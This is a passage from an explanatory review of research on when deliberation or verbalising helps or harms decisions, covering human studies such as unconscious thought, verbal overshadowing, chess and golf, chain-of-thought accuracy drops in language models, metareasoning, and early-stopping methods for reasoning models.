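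Acker then combined 17 experiments, with 888 participants in total, in a meta-analysis. To compare experiments that used different scales, Acker measured the advantage of distraction in standard deviations, the typical spread of individual scores. The average advantage was 0.25, but the margin of error included zero. Only five experiments had found a statistically significant effect, all in favour of distraction, and these five had the largest effects and the smallest samples.

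By 2012, Nieuwenstein and van Rijn had counted 55 published experiments. People chose better after distraction than after deliberation in 25 of them and worse in four. The other 26 found no significant difference.

Defenders of the theory replied that the effect depends on how researchers run the experiment. In 2011, Madelon Strick, Dijksterhuis and colleagues published their own meta-analysis, which included unpublished data and found an average advantage of 0.22. The effect was larger when the choice was complex, when participants saw all the facts about one option before the next, when pictures accompanied the facts, and when the distraction was a word search instead of anagrams. Failed replications might therefore have used the wrong conditions.

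Nieuwenstein and van Rijn tried to follow this recipe. In their first experiment, 48 students each made two choices, one after deliberating and one after a word search. They picked the best option 52.1% of the time after deliberating and 62.5% after the word search, a difference of five students that could easily be due to chance. Three more experiments tested whether distraction would help people who were mentally tired or had more options to consider. None showed a significant advantage for distraction, and one that made the choice more complex showed an advantage for deliberation.

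### The large replication

Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, repeated the first of these experiments with 399 students, again following the defenders' procedure. Every student made one choice after deliberating and another after a three-minute word search. They chose the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% of the time after the word search. The difference of 3.7 percentage points has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is compatible with no effect or a small one, but not with the 35-point gap in the original car study.

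To measure how strongly this result counted against the theory, Nieuwenstein and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. One hypothesis was that distraction has no advantage, and the other was that it has an advantage of about the size the theory's supporters had found in six experiments. The data were 7.83 times as likely under the hypothesis of no advantage. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give the supporters' hypothesis a probability of about 11%. The factor would be smaller if the supporters had predicted a smaller effect.

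Nieuwenstein and colleagues also combined 61 results from experiments of this type, including their own. Twelve significantly favoured distraction, four significantly favoured deliberation and 45 showed no significant difference. The average advantage for distraction was small but statistically significant, at 0.15 standard deviations.

This average may be too high because of publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish striking results and leave others unpublished. Small studies vary more by chance than large ones, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect. In this collection, many small studies showed large advantages for distraction, but few showed equally large advantages for deliberation. A method called trim and fill estimates which studies are missing and adds imaginary ones to balance the results. With ten added, the average advantage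 fell to 0.018.

The correction assumes that the lopsided pattern comes from missing studies, but the pattern could also arise if small studies used conditions where the effect was stronger. Nieuwenstein and colleagues think this unlikely because all the experiments used much the same task. Their large replication is better evidence because it doesn't need the correction.

In the six experiments by supporters, 62% of distracted participants chose the best option, almost the same as in the large replication. The whole difference is among those who deliberated, of whom only 31% chose well in the earlier experiments, compared with 58% in the replication. Ordinary sampling error can't explain such a gap, since 172 people deliberated in the earlier experiments. Selection probably contributed, because Nieuwenstein and colleagues picked those six experiments for having reported an advantage for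 distraction. The materials also varied. But something unidentified about the earlier experiments may have made deliberation go badly.

### Doctors and diagnoses

Some researchers suggested that doctors, too, might diagnose difficult cases better after a distraction. The idea began with a 2010 experiment in which clinical psychology students read two complex case histories. Those who then spent four minutes on a word puzzle diagnosed the cases more accurately than those who spent the same time thinking about them.

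Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks (2015), in *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect*, combined this study with the three later studies of medical decisions and found no reliable advantage for distraction. Distraction appeared to help students slightly and to make experienced doctors slightly worse, although neither estimate was clearly different from zero. Dijksterhuis and his colleagues had predicted that experts would benefit more.

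The table gives the estimates from the four meta-analyses, with the ranges that their margins of error allow. Positive numbers favour distraction.

| Meta-analysis | Average advantage of distraction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Acker, 17 experiments | 0.25 | −0.02 to 0.52 |
| Strick and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.13 to 0.31 |
| Nieuwenstein and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.26 |
| Nieuwenstein and colleagues, corrected for publication bias | 0.02 | −0.10 to 0.14 |
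| Vadillo and colleagues, medical decisions | 0.14 | −0.16 to 0.43 |

The meta-analyses share many of the same experiments, so their four positive averages are much weaker evidence for the effect than four independent estimates would be.

### Why this does not clear deliberation

John Bargh, who defended the theory in 2011, countered its critics by pointing out that if distracted people choose as well as people who deliberate, deliberation doesn't seem to help either. Vadillo and colleagues likewise acknowledge that deliberation did not consistently beat the alternatives in medical decisions.

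The most likely explanation is that most participants had made up their minds while reading. In the large replication, the half of the students who could deliberate for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average. In one of the medical studies, the median was seven seconds. If people have already chosen, the distracted group remembers its choice and the deliberating group looks for reasons to confirm it. An experiment like this can't show that deliberation is harmless, because participants do hardly any deliberating that could change their choice.

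Requiring people to deliberate for a long time doesn't ensure that they do. In Nieuwenstein and van Rijn's first experiment, students had three minutes to think but said they needed 39 seconds on average. Two-thirds said they spent the rest of the time thinking about something else.

To find out whether deliberation does harm, we need to compare it with deciding immediately rather than with doing a puzzle. Acker made this comparison using 13 sets of data and found a difference of 0.08 standard deviations in favour of deliberation, too small to distinguish from zero. The large replication also randomly assigned students either to wait the full three minutes before choosing or to stop deliberating when they liked. Those who had to wait chose the best option 59.4% of the time, compared with 56.9% for those who could stop early. There is no sign that the extra time hurt, although a difference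 of several points either way could have gone undetected.

These experiments also tested only one kind of deliberation. Participants had to think about dozens of facts they could no longer see, which few people would do when buying a real car. Unlike the jam tasters, they did not have to write down their reasons. A person could therefore reject the unconscious thought advantage and still believe that analysing reasons can make a preference worse.

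### Asking for two answers

A more direct way to test deliberation is to ask the same person to answer twice, first immediately and then after reflection. Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced this two-response method in 2011. In *Fast Logic?* (2017), Bence Bago and Wim De Neys made the method stricter. Participants had to give their first answer before a tight deadline while remembering a pattern of dots, which left them little capacity for deliberation. They then saw the problem again and could take their time.

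Bago and De Neys chose problems in which a tempting answer conflicts with the logically correct one. They later used the famous bat-and-ball puzzle, which has the same kind of conflict. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

Suppose 100 people answer a question before and after deliberating. Of these, 40 are right both times, 46 are wrong both times, ten go from wrong to right, and four go from right to wrong. Deliberation spoiled four answers, but accuracy rose from 44% to 50%. Reporting only the four spoiled answers would be as misleading as counting only the correct answers that a language model abandons.

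In the experiments, people usually kept their first answer. Most of those who ended up right had been right from the start, which surprised psychologists who saw deliberation mainly as a way to correct bad intuitions. Changes from right to wrong were uncommon, and on the bat-and-ball puzzle, changes from wrong to right outnumbered them. Deliberation helped less than the older theory implied, but it wasn't generally harmful.

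Some people guess before and after deliberating, so their answers can change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, by chance. A change from right to wrong therefore doesn't always show that deliberation did harm. There would be evidence of harm only if more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

The method may also underestimate how much deliberation can change people's answers, because people who have just given an answer may be reluctant to abandon it. The problems suit deliberation well, since a person can reach the correct answer by following rules. Nobody can work out from rules which jam they will enjoy, so the results are compatible with Wilson and Schooler's. They also provide little evidence about abilities that people find hard to put into words, such as recognising a face or performing a practised movement.

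### Chess players' thinking time

Chess players use both fast intuition and slow calculation, and a strong program can score every move. Experts can often see a good move at a glance, so they might seem the most likely to switch to a worse one after thinking longer.

In a 2012 paper, *The Role of Intuition and Deliberative Thinking in Experts' Superior Tactical Decision-Making*, Jerad Moxley and colleagues had chess players think aloud while solving tactical problems. They used a chess program to compare the first move each player mentioned with the move the player finally chose. Both experts and weaker players chose better moves after deliberating, whether the problem was easy, medium or difficult. The experts' first moves were also better than the weaker players' first moves.

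Because each player's first and final moves come from the same position, differences in difficulty can't explain the improvement. But the first move a player mentions isn't always the one they would have played if forced to move at once. The problems also had clear best moves, so players had good reason to keep looking. In a quiet position with several reasonable moves, more thought may help less.

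Records of real games seem to give a different result. In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), Uwe Sunde, Dainis Zegners and Anthony Strittmatter studied professional games move by move and found that faster decisions tended to be better. This does not show that professionals should think less.

Players choose how long to think, so difficulty distorts this comparison, as it does when comparing long and short chains of thought from language models. A player may take five seconds over an obvious recapture, which is almost certainly right, and 20 minutes over a sacrifice that is right half the time. With only five seconds to consider the sacrifice, the player would probably make a worse decision.

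Comparing only positions of similar difficulty doesn't fully solve the problem. One of two equally strong players may recognise a position from an earlier game and move quickly and well, while the other has to calculate and is more likely to make a mistake.

A fairer comparison uses time limits that the players don't set for themselves. In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared grandmasters' mistakes in slow games and in rapid games, which allow far less time. The grandmasters made more mistakes, and larger ones, in the rapid games. This is good evidence that more time helps experts on the whole, although it can't show whether the twentieth minute on a single move helps.

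## Does putting thoughts into words harm people, and do models share the problem?

Jonathan Schooler, who ran the jam experiment with Timothy Wilson, proposed in 2002 that verbal thinking does harm when it draws people away from the kind of mental processing a task needs. For example, most people can recognise a friend's face at once but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. If they rely on their description, they lose most of what they know. If this mismatch hypothesis is right, words should do little harm when they convey the relevant information well. Schooler and his colleagues found no harm to memory for a spoken statement or to solving logic problems.

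Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used this kind of research to predict where chain of thought would make language models less accurate. They expected harm in three of the six tasks they tested, and found it in all three. They thought harm was less likely in the other three, where the results were mixed. The human evidence behind the predictions is strong for faces and weaker elsewhere, and some of the models' failures don't fit the hypothesis.

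### Describing a face

In 1990, Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a short video of a bank robbery. After 20 minutes on another task, half of them spent five minutes describing the robber, while the rest did something unrelated. Everyone then looked for him among eight similar faces. According to Liu and colleagues, 64% of those who hadn't described him picked the right face, compared with 38% of those who had. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

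Later studies found smaller effects. A 2001 meta-analysis put the average at about 12 percentage points, and publication bias may have inflated even that.

To get a better estimate, laboratories in ten countries repeated the experiment with the original video and line-up. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues report the results in *Registered Replication Report* (2014). By mistake, the agreed instructions put the description before the 20-minute break instead of after it. One laboratory noticed the mistake before anyone had analysed the data, and 22 of the 31 then ran a second experiment in the intended order.

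| Order of events | Laboratories | Drop in correct identifications | 95% range | Drop in the 1990 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, description, break, line-up | 31 | 4 points | 1 to 7 | 22 points |
| Video, break, description, line-up | 22 | 16 points | 12 to 20 | 25 points |

All 22 laboratories found a drop when the description came just before the line-up, and their results differed no more than chance would produce. When the description came earlier, no laboratory could rule out zero effect on its own, and the effect was detectable only when they combined their data.

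The smaller drop after a 20-minute break before the line-up suggests that people can recover their original memory of a face once the description is no longer fresh. If describing the face permanently damaged the memory, the break should not help much. But changing the order also changed how long people waited before describing the robber, and Alogna and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two delays. The drop may have been smaller because descriptions written straight after the video were more accurate.

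Police would need to know which delay causes the harm. If it comes from describing a suspect immediately before seeing a line-up, it has little practical importance, because witnesses rarely do that. If it comes from waiting before giving a description, it could affect most witnesses.

Describing the robber may also have made people more cautious. Among participants who failed to pick him, those who had described him were less likely to choose an innocent face and more likely to say that he wasn't there. Suppose that out of 100 witnesses, 60 would pick the robber, 25 would pick someone else and 15 would pick nobody. If describing him leads a fifth of each of the first two groups to pick nobody instead, correct identifications fall from 60 to 48 and false ones from 25 to 20, even though nobody's memory has got worse.

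The robber was in every line-up, so being more reluctant to pick someone could only lower a participant's score. In a real case, where the suspect may be innocent, fewer false identifications might justify some missed ones. The replication is very good evidence that describing a face changes what people do at a line-up, but it doesn't show how much of the change comes from poorer recognition rather than greater caution.

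### Finding the pattern in strings of letters

In artificial grammar experiments, people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules. To set the rules, the researcher draws a small network of points joined by lettered arrows, and every route from start to finish spells a valid string. One of Liu and colleagues' networks produces strings such as FDXDC, DGBDC and DGUMQR. After studying such examples, people do better than chance at telling new valid strings from invalid ones, although they can't say how.

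Arthur Reber reported in 1976 that people did worse when he told them to look for the rules. Liu and colleagues note that only some later studies found the same harm. They also cite a 1993 experiment by Marte Fallshore and Schooler in which people who put their knowledge into words judged new strings less accurately.

People who search for rules may settle on a wrong one and stop noticing other patterns. Describing the strings afterwards could do harm in a different way, because people have already learned the patterns but may rely on a description that leaves most of them out. Of the two tasks, only describing the strings closely resembles describing a face.

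### Explaining cases that break the rule

People usually learn better when they explain the material to themselves, partly because explaining encourages them to look for general patterns. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, tested whether explaining would do harm when the pattern has exceptions.

In the first experiment, 240 people learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two types, called Dax and Kez. Each vehicle had its own colour, so anyone who memorised the colours could get every answer right. The descriptions also suggested that one type suited cold climates and the other warm ones. This pattern always held for half the participants, but failed on two of the ten vehicles for the rest.

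After each guess, participants learned the right answer. Some then had to explain aloud why the vehicle might belong to that type, while others said aloud whatever they were thinking. They went through the list until they got all ten right or had tried 15 times.

When the pattern had exceptions, the explainers learned more slowly than the people who just thought aloud, and 52% of them never got all ten right, compared with 25% of the other group. When the pattern always held, the explainers learned slightly faster, though the difference could have been due to chance. In both conditions, explaining improved people's knowledge of the climate clues and worsened their knowledge of the colours.

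In a second experiment, 164 people tried to learn which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Giving followed patterns based on age and personality. When the patterns had exceptions, explaining led to more errors, mainly on those exceptions. Explaining made no clear difference when there were none.

Both groups in the first experiment talked throughout, so talking can't explain the difference between them. The harm came from looking for a general pattern in a task where remembering individual cases worked better. This is still a mismatch between a way of thinking and a task, but language didn't fail to carry the information, since the colour of a vehicle is easy to put into words.

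### Talking about a golf putt

Some athletes say that thinking about a movement spoils it. In 2008, Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson tested a version of this claim with 80 golfers at two levels of skill. The golfers putted until they holed three balls in a row. They then spent five minutes either describing what they had done or doing an unrelated verbal task, and putted until they holed three in a row again.

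Among the more skilled golfers, those who had described their putting needed about twice as many attempts as those who hadn't. The less skilled golfers showed no clear effect. In the University of Michigan's *Overthinking and motor skills*, Flegal attributes the result to a mismatch between memories people can put into words and the less verbal memories that support skills. In the University of St Andrews' *Putting off the perfect putt?*, Anderson suggests that beginners are unaffected because they have little skill to disrupt. He thinks top professionals may also be unaffected if they are well practiced at talking about their technique.

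These suggestions are plausible, but they allow for harm at middling skill and none at low or high skill, which makes the theory harder to test. A later experiment with 80 people who had never played golf gave it little support. Half learned to putt from close to the hole and rarely missed. The others learned from further away, missed about half the time, and reported trying out more ideas about technique. If the mismatch hypothesis is right, describing the movement should do more harm to the first group, whose skill depended less on ideas they could state.

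Instead, the clearest sign of harm was in the second group. After the task, everyone in this group putted from slightly closer than before. Those who had done a word puzzle improved from 24.8 to 30.5 balls holed out of 40, while those who had described their putting improved from 26.3 to 28.8. This difference in improvement was statistically significant, but the result fell short of significance in a second analysis, which predicted each person's score from all their earlier putts. The experiment also differed too much from Flegal and Anderson's to count as a direct replication.

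Paying attention to a movement while making it is different from putting it into words, since a golfer can focus on her wrists without describing them. Several studies in the early 2000s found that focusing on the mechanics of a skill made experts perform worse but did not harm beginners' performance and sometimes improved it.

Some kinds of thinking may still help experts. In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, golfers said their thoughts aloud, and both more and less skilled players reported more thoughts on difficult putts. The study concludes that skill depends partly on better mental representations for planning and analysis. A golfer uses such representations when she works out how the ground slopes before she putts, which may help her even if thinking about her grip would not. But players could have reported more thoughts on harder putts because those putts were harder, so the study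 doesn't show that the thinking improved them.

### Six human tasks for language models

Liu and colleagues adapted six tasks on which earlier studies had reported that people did worse when they deliberated or thought in words. On each task, they compared a model's direct answers with its answers after a chain of thought. Most of the models dated from 2024, and all except OpenAI's o1-preview reasoned at length only when prompted to.

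| Task | Reported effect on people | Effect of chain of thought on models |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a string fits a hidden grammar | Describing the pattern lowers accuracy | Less accurate in seven of eight models |
| Match a face | Describing the face lowers accuracy | Less accurate in all six models |
| Learn labels with exceptions | Explaining slows learning | Slower in all three models |
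| Spot a contradiction | Explaining how both statements could be true makes it harder to notice | Two models improved greatly, one slightly, and two mostly got worse |
| Judge how much water to put in a second glass so that both reach the rim at the same tilt | Verbal thinking is less accurate than imagining the movement | No clear change in five models |
| Choose the best of four flats | Deliberating leads to worse choices than a distraction | Mostly better in three models; a fourth often gave no answer |

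For the grammar task, Liu and colleagues generated 100 networks and wrote 44 test strings for each. Half were valid, and the others differed from a valid string by one letter. The model saw 15 valid examples before each question. In the face task, it saw a picture of a person and had to find the same person among five other pictures. All the faces in a problem matched the same brief description, such as a middle-aged woman with long, curly brown hair.

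Four models took both tests. Guessing would score 50% on the strings and 20% on the faces.

| Model | Strings, direct answer | Strings, chain of thought | Faces, direct answer | Faces, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 54.6% |

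GPT-4o's score on the strings fell the most because its direct answers were unusually good. With a chain of thought, all eight models scored between 51% and 68%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest with a chain of thought, but its direct answers were worse than those of Claude 3 Opus, so its score had less room to fall.

The face result is less uniform than "all six models" suggests. The two models missing from the table scored below chance even without reasoning, often because they answered that every picture showed the same person, so their further decline is weak evidence about face recognition. The drops in GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini are much stronger evidence.

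The vehicle task was close to the human version, with a licence plate in place of the colour. GPT-4o took an average of 2.9 rounds to label all ten vehicles correctly when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first, an increase of 331%. Reasoning first also raised the average from 2.3 rounds to 6.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 2.4 to 5.5 for Claude 3 Opus. Even after 15 rounds, GPT-4o got only about eight of the ten vehicles right when it reasoned, the same number that fitted the climate pattern. It could have just looked up each plate, because the earlier answers were all in its prompt.

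Reasoning did help GPT-4o in the first round, when it had no earlier answers to look up and a sensible guess was the best it could do.

### The 36-point drop

The paper's most striking figure, a fall of 36.3 percentage points on the strings, comes from comparing two different models. On a sample of 440 questions, o1-preview, which always reasons, scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o, answering directly, scored 94.0%. The models also differ in their training, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

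The paper's appendix allows a fairer comparison, between GPT-4o with and without a chain of thought. On those 440 questions, GPT-4o scored 62.5% with a chain of thought, 31.5 points lower than without one. That drop accounts for most of the headline figure. But the sample covered only ten of the 100 networks. On the full set, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 23.1 points, which is still a large drop and is the best estimate of the harm to GPT-4o.

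Liu and colleagues tried several ways to make the reasoning more accurate. Having GPT-4o write five lines of thought and vote for the best raised its score on the sample only to 64.5%. Telling it to look at which letters appear next to each other, a useful clue in these networks, raised it to 68.4%. Reasoning also lowered accuracy on somewhat simpler networks, but not on the simplest, where the answers were perfect with or without it.

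### Do the failures have the same cause?

Liu and colleagues argue that people and models may both be limited by what language expresses well and by the kinds of pattern it encourages, though they say they aren't claiming that the two think alike. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) also presents the results as a parallel between people and models. But some of the follow-up experiments don't fit psychologists' explanations for the human failures.

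In the original face task, the candidates shared a description, so words could hardly distinguish them. Liu and colleagues also tested an easier version in which the candidates had different descriptions. If words were the problem, reasoning should have done less harm here, because the model could have noted that the person had short grey hair and ruled out the others. Instead, reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 61% to 32%, a larger drop than on the original task. This result counts against the mismatch hypothesis, though Liu and colleagues take it as a sign that the effect is general. The test covered only one model and 100 problems.

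The models also had access to all the pictures while they wrote, whereas people in the robbery experiment wrote their descriptions from memory, before they saw the line-up. A fading memory of a face therefore can't explain the models' mistakes in comparing pictures.

The vehicle task seems a closer match, since both people and models overused a general pattern. But in another version, Liu and colleagues replaced the licence plates with a plate type that was always 0 for one class and 1 for the other. This rule was simple and had no exceptions, so someone looking for a broad pattern should have adopted it. Yet with a chain of thought, GPT-4o failed to label the whole list correctly within seven rounds in 29 of 30 trials. It may have favoured general patterns less than features that are easy to discuss, such as whether a vehicle drives on glaciers.

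In the version with ordinary plates, the problem disappeared when Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to focus on the licence plate and check whether it had seen the same one before. GPT-4o then learned every list by the second round, with or without reasoning. So it could put the right method into words and follow it, but didn't choose it unprompted.

The paper's example of a failure on the strings also looks like an ordinary mistake. GPT-4o wrote that all 15 examples had seven letters, when only six of them did, and then rejected a valid string because it had six letters. A person might also invent a false rule, but this one came from miscounting rather than from the difficulty of describing the grammar. We can't tell from one example how often this happened.

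The tasks where models did *not* get worse are no easier to interpret. Liu and colleagues suggest that models chose flats well because they could reread all the facts, whereas people had to remember them. Rereading probably helped the models, but the human effect has largely failed to replicate (see the previous section), so there may be no difference to explain. On the contradiction task, they suggest that models had an advantage because their training included a great deal of formal logic. This explanation fits GPT-4o, whose score on one set of statements rose from 53% to 94%, better than it fits Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose score fell from 73% to 68%. They also acknowledge that adapting the tasks might have removed the harm.

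Another paper found a similarly loose resemblance. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gave the reasoning model R1 sentences that people find hard to process, such as "More people have been to Paris than I have", which sounds sensible until one tries to say what it means. R1 wrote more about these than about ordinary sentences. But it often produced roughly 1,000 tokens for an ordinary sentence, and sometimes roughly 3,000. The paper concludes that there is good reason to doubt any deeper similarity to human thought.

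A list of human failures could still help find failures in models, even if the causes differ. Liu and colleagues tested this using a broad review of earlier research, which contained 378 comparisons of direct answers with chains of thought. They drew 50 of these comparisons at random, 100,000 times, and the average decline was never as large as in their own 50 results.

This overstates the evidence, because the 50 results come from only six tasks. If reasoning hurts performance on a task, most models will do worse on it, and each one counts as a separate success for the method. The method looks promising, with clear declines in three of the six tasks, but six tasks are too few to show how well it would predict the result on a new task.

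### Newer models

A brief search found no reruns of the six tasks on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from *SyntaxBench* (2026), which somewhat resembles the grammar task because it tests models on the individual characters in a string. It compares two models' performance with reasoning on and off.

In *SyntaxBench*, Qwen3.6-27B did better without reasoning when the prompt included one worked example, and reasoning made it worse at recognising palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. For Gemma4-31B, reasoning made almost no difference on four tasks where it already scored close to perfect. *SyntaxBench* suggests that a chain of thought adds variation to answers that were already nearly always right. These results show that reasoning can still make a 2026 model worse at simple tasks, but they don't support the mismatch hypothesis, since the rule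 for a palindrome is easy to put into words.

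## Can an agent tell when to stop thinking?

Someone who has seen test results can switch off a model's reasoning on tasks where reasoning lowers accuracy. But an agent working alone has to decide partway through its thinking whether to continue.

The standard rule from metareasoning is to keep computing as long as the expected improvement in the choice outweighs the extra time and computation. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this rule to language models.

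When an agent decides whether to keep thinking, the expected improvement has to include what later steps could add. Suppose a model's immediate answer is right 60% of the time. After one step of reasoning, accuracy falls to 58% because the model is halfway through an argument, and after two steps it rises to 75%. If we deduct two percentage points for each step to account for the extra thinking, a model that looks only one step ahead will stop at once. But two steps are worth 75 − 4 = 71, so it should continue. *Learning When to Think* (2026) proves more generally that stopping is best exactly when no later stopping point is worth more after the deduction for reaching it.

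Looking only one step ahead is much easier. Hay and colleagues show that this one-step rule never continues when the ideal rule would stop. But it often stops too early, because it can take several computations to change the preferred action.

They also prove that an ideal agent's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost to each computation. In the first section's choice between A and B, knowing B's exact value would be worth about 0.40. If each computation reduced utility by 0.05, an ideal agent would run at most about eight on average.

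### Why the rule misses harmful thinking

The rule relies on the agent's own estimate of the improvement. The agent in the first section estimated its computation's error at 1 when it was 6. If it followed the rule, it would give up as much as 0.32 to run a computation that makes its choices worse.

By Good's theorem, a coherent agent never expects more thinking to worsen its choices if the thinking takes no time or other resources. Its only reason to stop is therefore that thinking does take them. Stopping for that reason can prevent wasteful thinking, but it cannot prevent harm that the agent's own beliefs give it no reason to expect.

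A second layer of deliberation has the same problem if it starts from the same beliefs. When the agent asks whether the computation is worth running, it again assumes an error of 1 and gets 0.32.

Horvitz (2021) points out in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* that resources spent on metareasoning, such as deciding when to stop thinking, are no longer available for the original problem. Lin (2015) finds in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* that deciding ideally when to plan and when to act takes appreciably more work than the planning itself. The agent must then decide how much time to spend on that decision, and so on without end. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) concludes that perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, although a little can do better than either.

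Lin tested an approximation that takes little computation on a simulated grid with strong winds, where an agent is penalized for each move and each round of planning. The program predicts the benefit of another round from how much the last one changed its estimates. In the simplest world, it beat every fixed planning schedule, including the best-tuned one. But this planner had an accurate model, and more planning could only tighten its estimates, so extra planning could waste time but was unlikely to make its decisions worse.

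Even there, the program could overestimate the value of another round of thinking. One version did so because it treated the estimates for different actions as if they changed independently, and it performed worse. Lin also tried predicting several rounds ahead, but errors accumulated from one prediction to the next and performance was poor, much as in the planners with inaccurate models.

### What outside feedback adds

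An agent can discover that it overrates its computations by comparing their results with what happens. Suppose the agent choosing between A and B later learns what B was worth. After 20 comparisons, it would probably put the typical error between 4 and 8, so it could no longer believe the error was 1.

The agent would find out much more slowly from its earnings alone. It loses 0.17 per choice on average, but individual results vary so much that it would need more than 200 choices to distinguish the loss from bad luck.

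Repeating the computation can expose an error only if the error varies from one run to the next, because results that all contain the same error will agree.

A second layer can still be useful if it has better information than the first or makes different mistakes. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) adds a separate component that decides what work an agent should do next. On four sets of tasks with three leading models, this improved results in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. The component's judgments of the agent's work were more reliable than the confidence of the parts doing that work. But it used more of the available budget, so the gain came from directing computation better rather than from stopping sooner.

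### Planners that adjust their horizon

A planner can test its horizon on held-out data, meaning records it didn't use to make the plan. Suppose the taxi driver has records of 20 trips in each direction. She plans for the whole shift using ten from each direction, and goes south only if south also looks better in the other ten from each.

When the two directions are equally likely to lead to the busy rank, she should go north for the extra £1. Using all her records at once, she would wrongly go south 21% of the time. With the held-out check, this falls to 6%, because a lucky streak has to occur in both halves of her records to mislead her.

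The check also makes her miss real differences. If southbound trips reach the rank 80% of the time and northbound trips 50%, she should go south. She does so about 89% of the time when she uses all the records together, but only 60% of the time with the check.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set the horizon separately for each state. Their agent learns the value of actions from experience and improves its estimates by imagining a few steps ahead with a model. The method, called AdaMVE, works like this:

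1. For each recorded step, the program measures how far the model's predicted next state was from the real one.
2. A neural network learns from these distances how much error to expect over one, two or more imagined steps from any state.
3. The agent averages the value estimates from all the horizons, giving less weight to those with larger expected errors.

Xiao and colleagues tested AdaMVE in a four-room maze, using a model that was correct in three rooms and random in the fourth. AdaMVE used the model to look ahead in the first three rooms and stopped using it in the fourth. It learned faster than an agent with no model and outperformed agents that always looked ahead one or three steps. An agent that always looked ahead five steps failed to learn properly.

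AdaMVE worked less well when the agent had to learn the model at the same time. The model kept changing, which made its errors hard to estimate, and AdaMVE did no better than simpler methods. Xiao and colleagues addressed this by training the model only on the half of the data with the smallest expected errors. The improved version outperformed the alternatives on every task they tried, although they averaged only five runs per method.

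### Path-finders that adjust their depth

The best lookahead depth for an agent crossing a game map depends on where the agent is. In *Lookahead Pathology in Real-Time Path-Finding*, Luštrek and Bulitko ran 1,000 problems at depths from 1 to 10. The best single depth was 1, with an average route length of 175.4. Using the best depth for each problem would have cut the average by 38.5%, to 107.9.

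That saving requires hindsight, so Luštrek and Bulitko tested whether an agent could choose the depth in advance. They calculated the best depth from every square of one map, for one goal. An agent that looked up the depth before each search averaged 113.3, compared with 253.2 for the best fixed depth.

Such tables for every possible goal would cover about 76 million pairs of squares, so they merged the 8,743 squares into 58 regions and calculated the best depth for one square in each. The average route was 169.3, which is 33.1% shorter than with the best fixed depth. So the best depth is partly predictable from nearby squares. With 12 regions, the average route was only 7% shorter.

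Preparing the table requires running the agent on the map beforehand, and Luštrek and Bulitko tested the table on only one map. Searching again after every move needs no table and shortened routes in their later study, but it takes more computation during the game.

### Stopping a language model early

Most programs that cut a chain of thought short pause it at intervals and look for signs that the model is ready to answer. Many insert the marker that ends the reasoning, collect a short trial answer, and let the original reasoning continue if the answer doesn't pass. They use various signals:

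- **Agreement.** The program stops when successive trial answers match. *Think Less, Know More* (2026) uses a finer version, stopping when another step barely changes the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers.
- **Confidence.** Razaviyayn and Feizi (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, track how confidence in the trial answers changes. They report that their method, CoDE-Stop, uses 25–50% fewer tokens than full reasoning.
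- **Repetition.** PUMA, from *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), looks for steps that only revisit earlier conclusions, then checks whether stopping is safe. The paper reports 26.2% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy.
- **Internal state.** A small additional program reads the model's internal numbers and estimates whether it needs more reasoning. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tests a simple version that stops once this score passes a threshold.

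*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten such methods on five models. The researchers recorded each model's full reasoning once and replayed it, so every method chose a stopping point in the same chain. The table gives average accuracy on maths and science questions for three of the models.

| Method | Signal | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
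|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | none | 82.4% | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| PUMA | repetition, then a check | 79.9% | 78.4% | 72.0% |
| Answer Convergence | agreement | 74.1% | 72.1% | 70.5% |
| CoDE-Stop | confidence | 60.1% | 59.0% | 50.4% |
| TERMINATOR | internal state | 45.0% | 63.3% | 28.6% |
| No reasoning | none | 38.1% | 51.3% | 29.7% |

PUMA lost about three points of accuracy on these models but 15 on Qwen3.5-4B. CoDE-Stop lost more than 20 points on four of the five models. Nguyen and colleagues mostly used the methods' default settings, so careful tuning might reduce the losses. A method based on uncertainty statistics kept full accuracy but saved few tokens.

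The most common failure was stopping before the model had a reliable answer. On questions designed to catch false beliefs and invented facts, stopping partway could be worse than not reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B scored 52.4% without reasoning, 56.9% with full reasoning, and 46.5% with DEER, another confidence-based stopping method.

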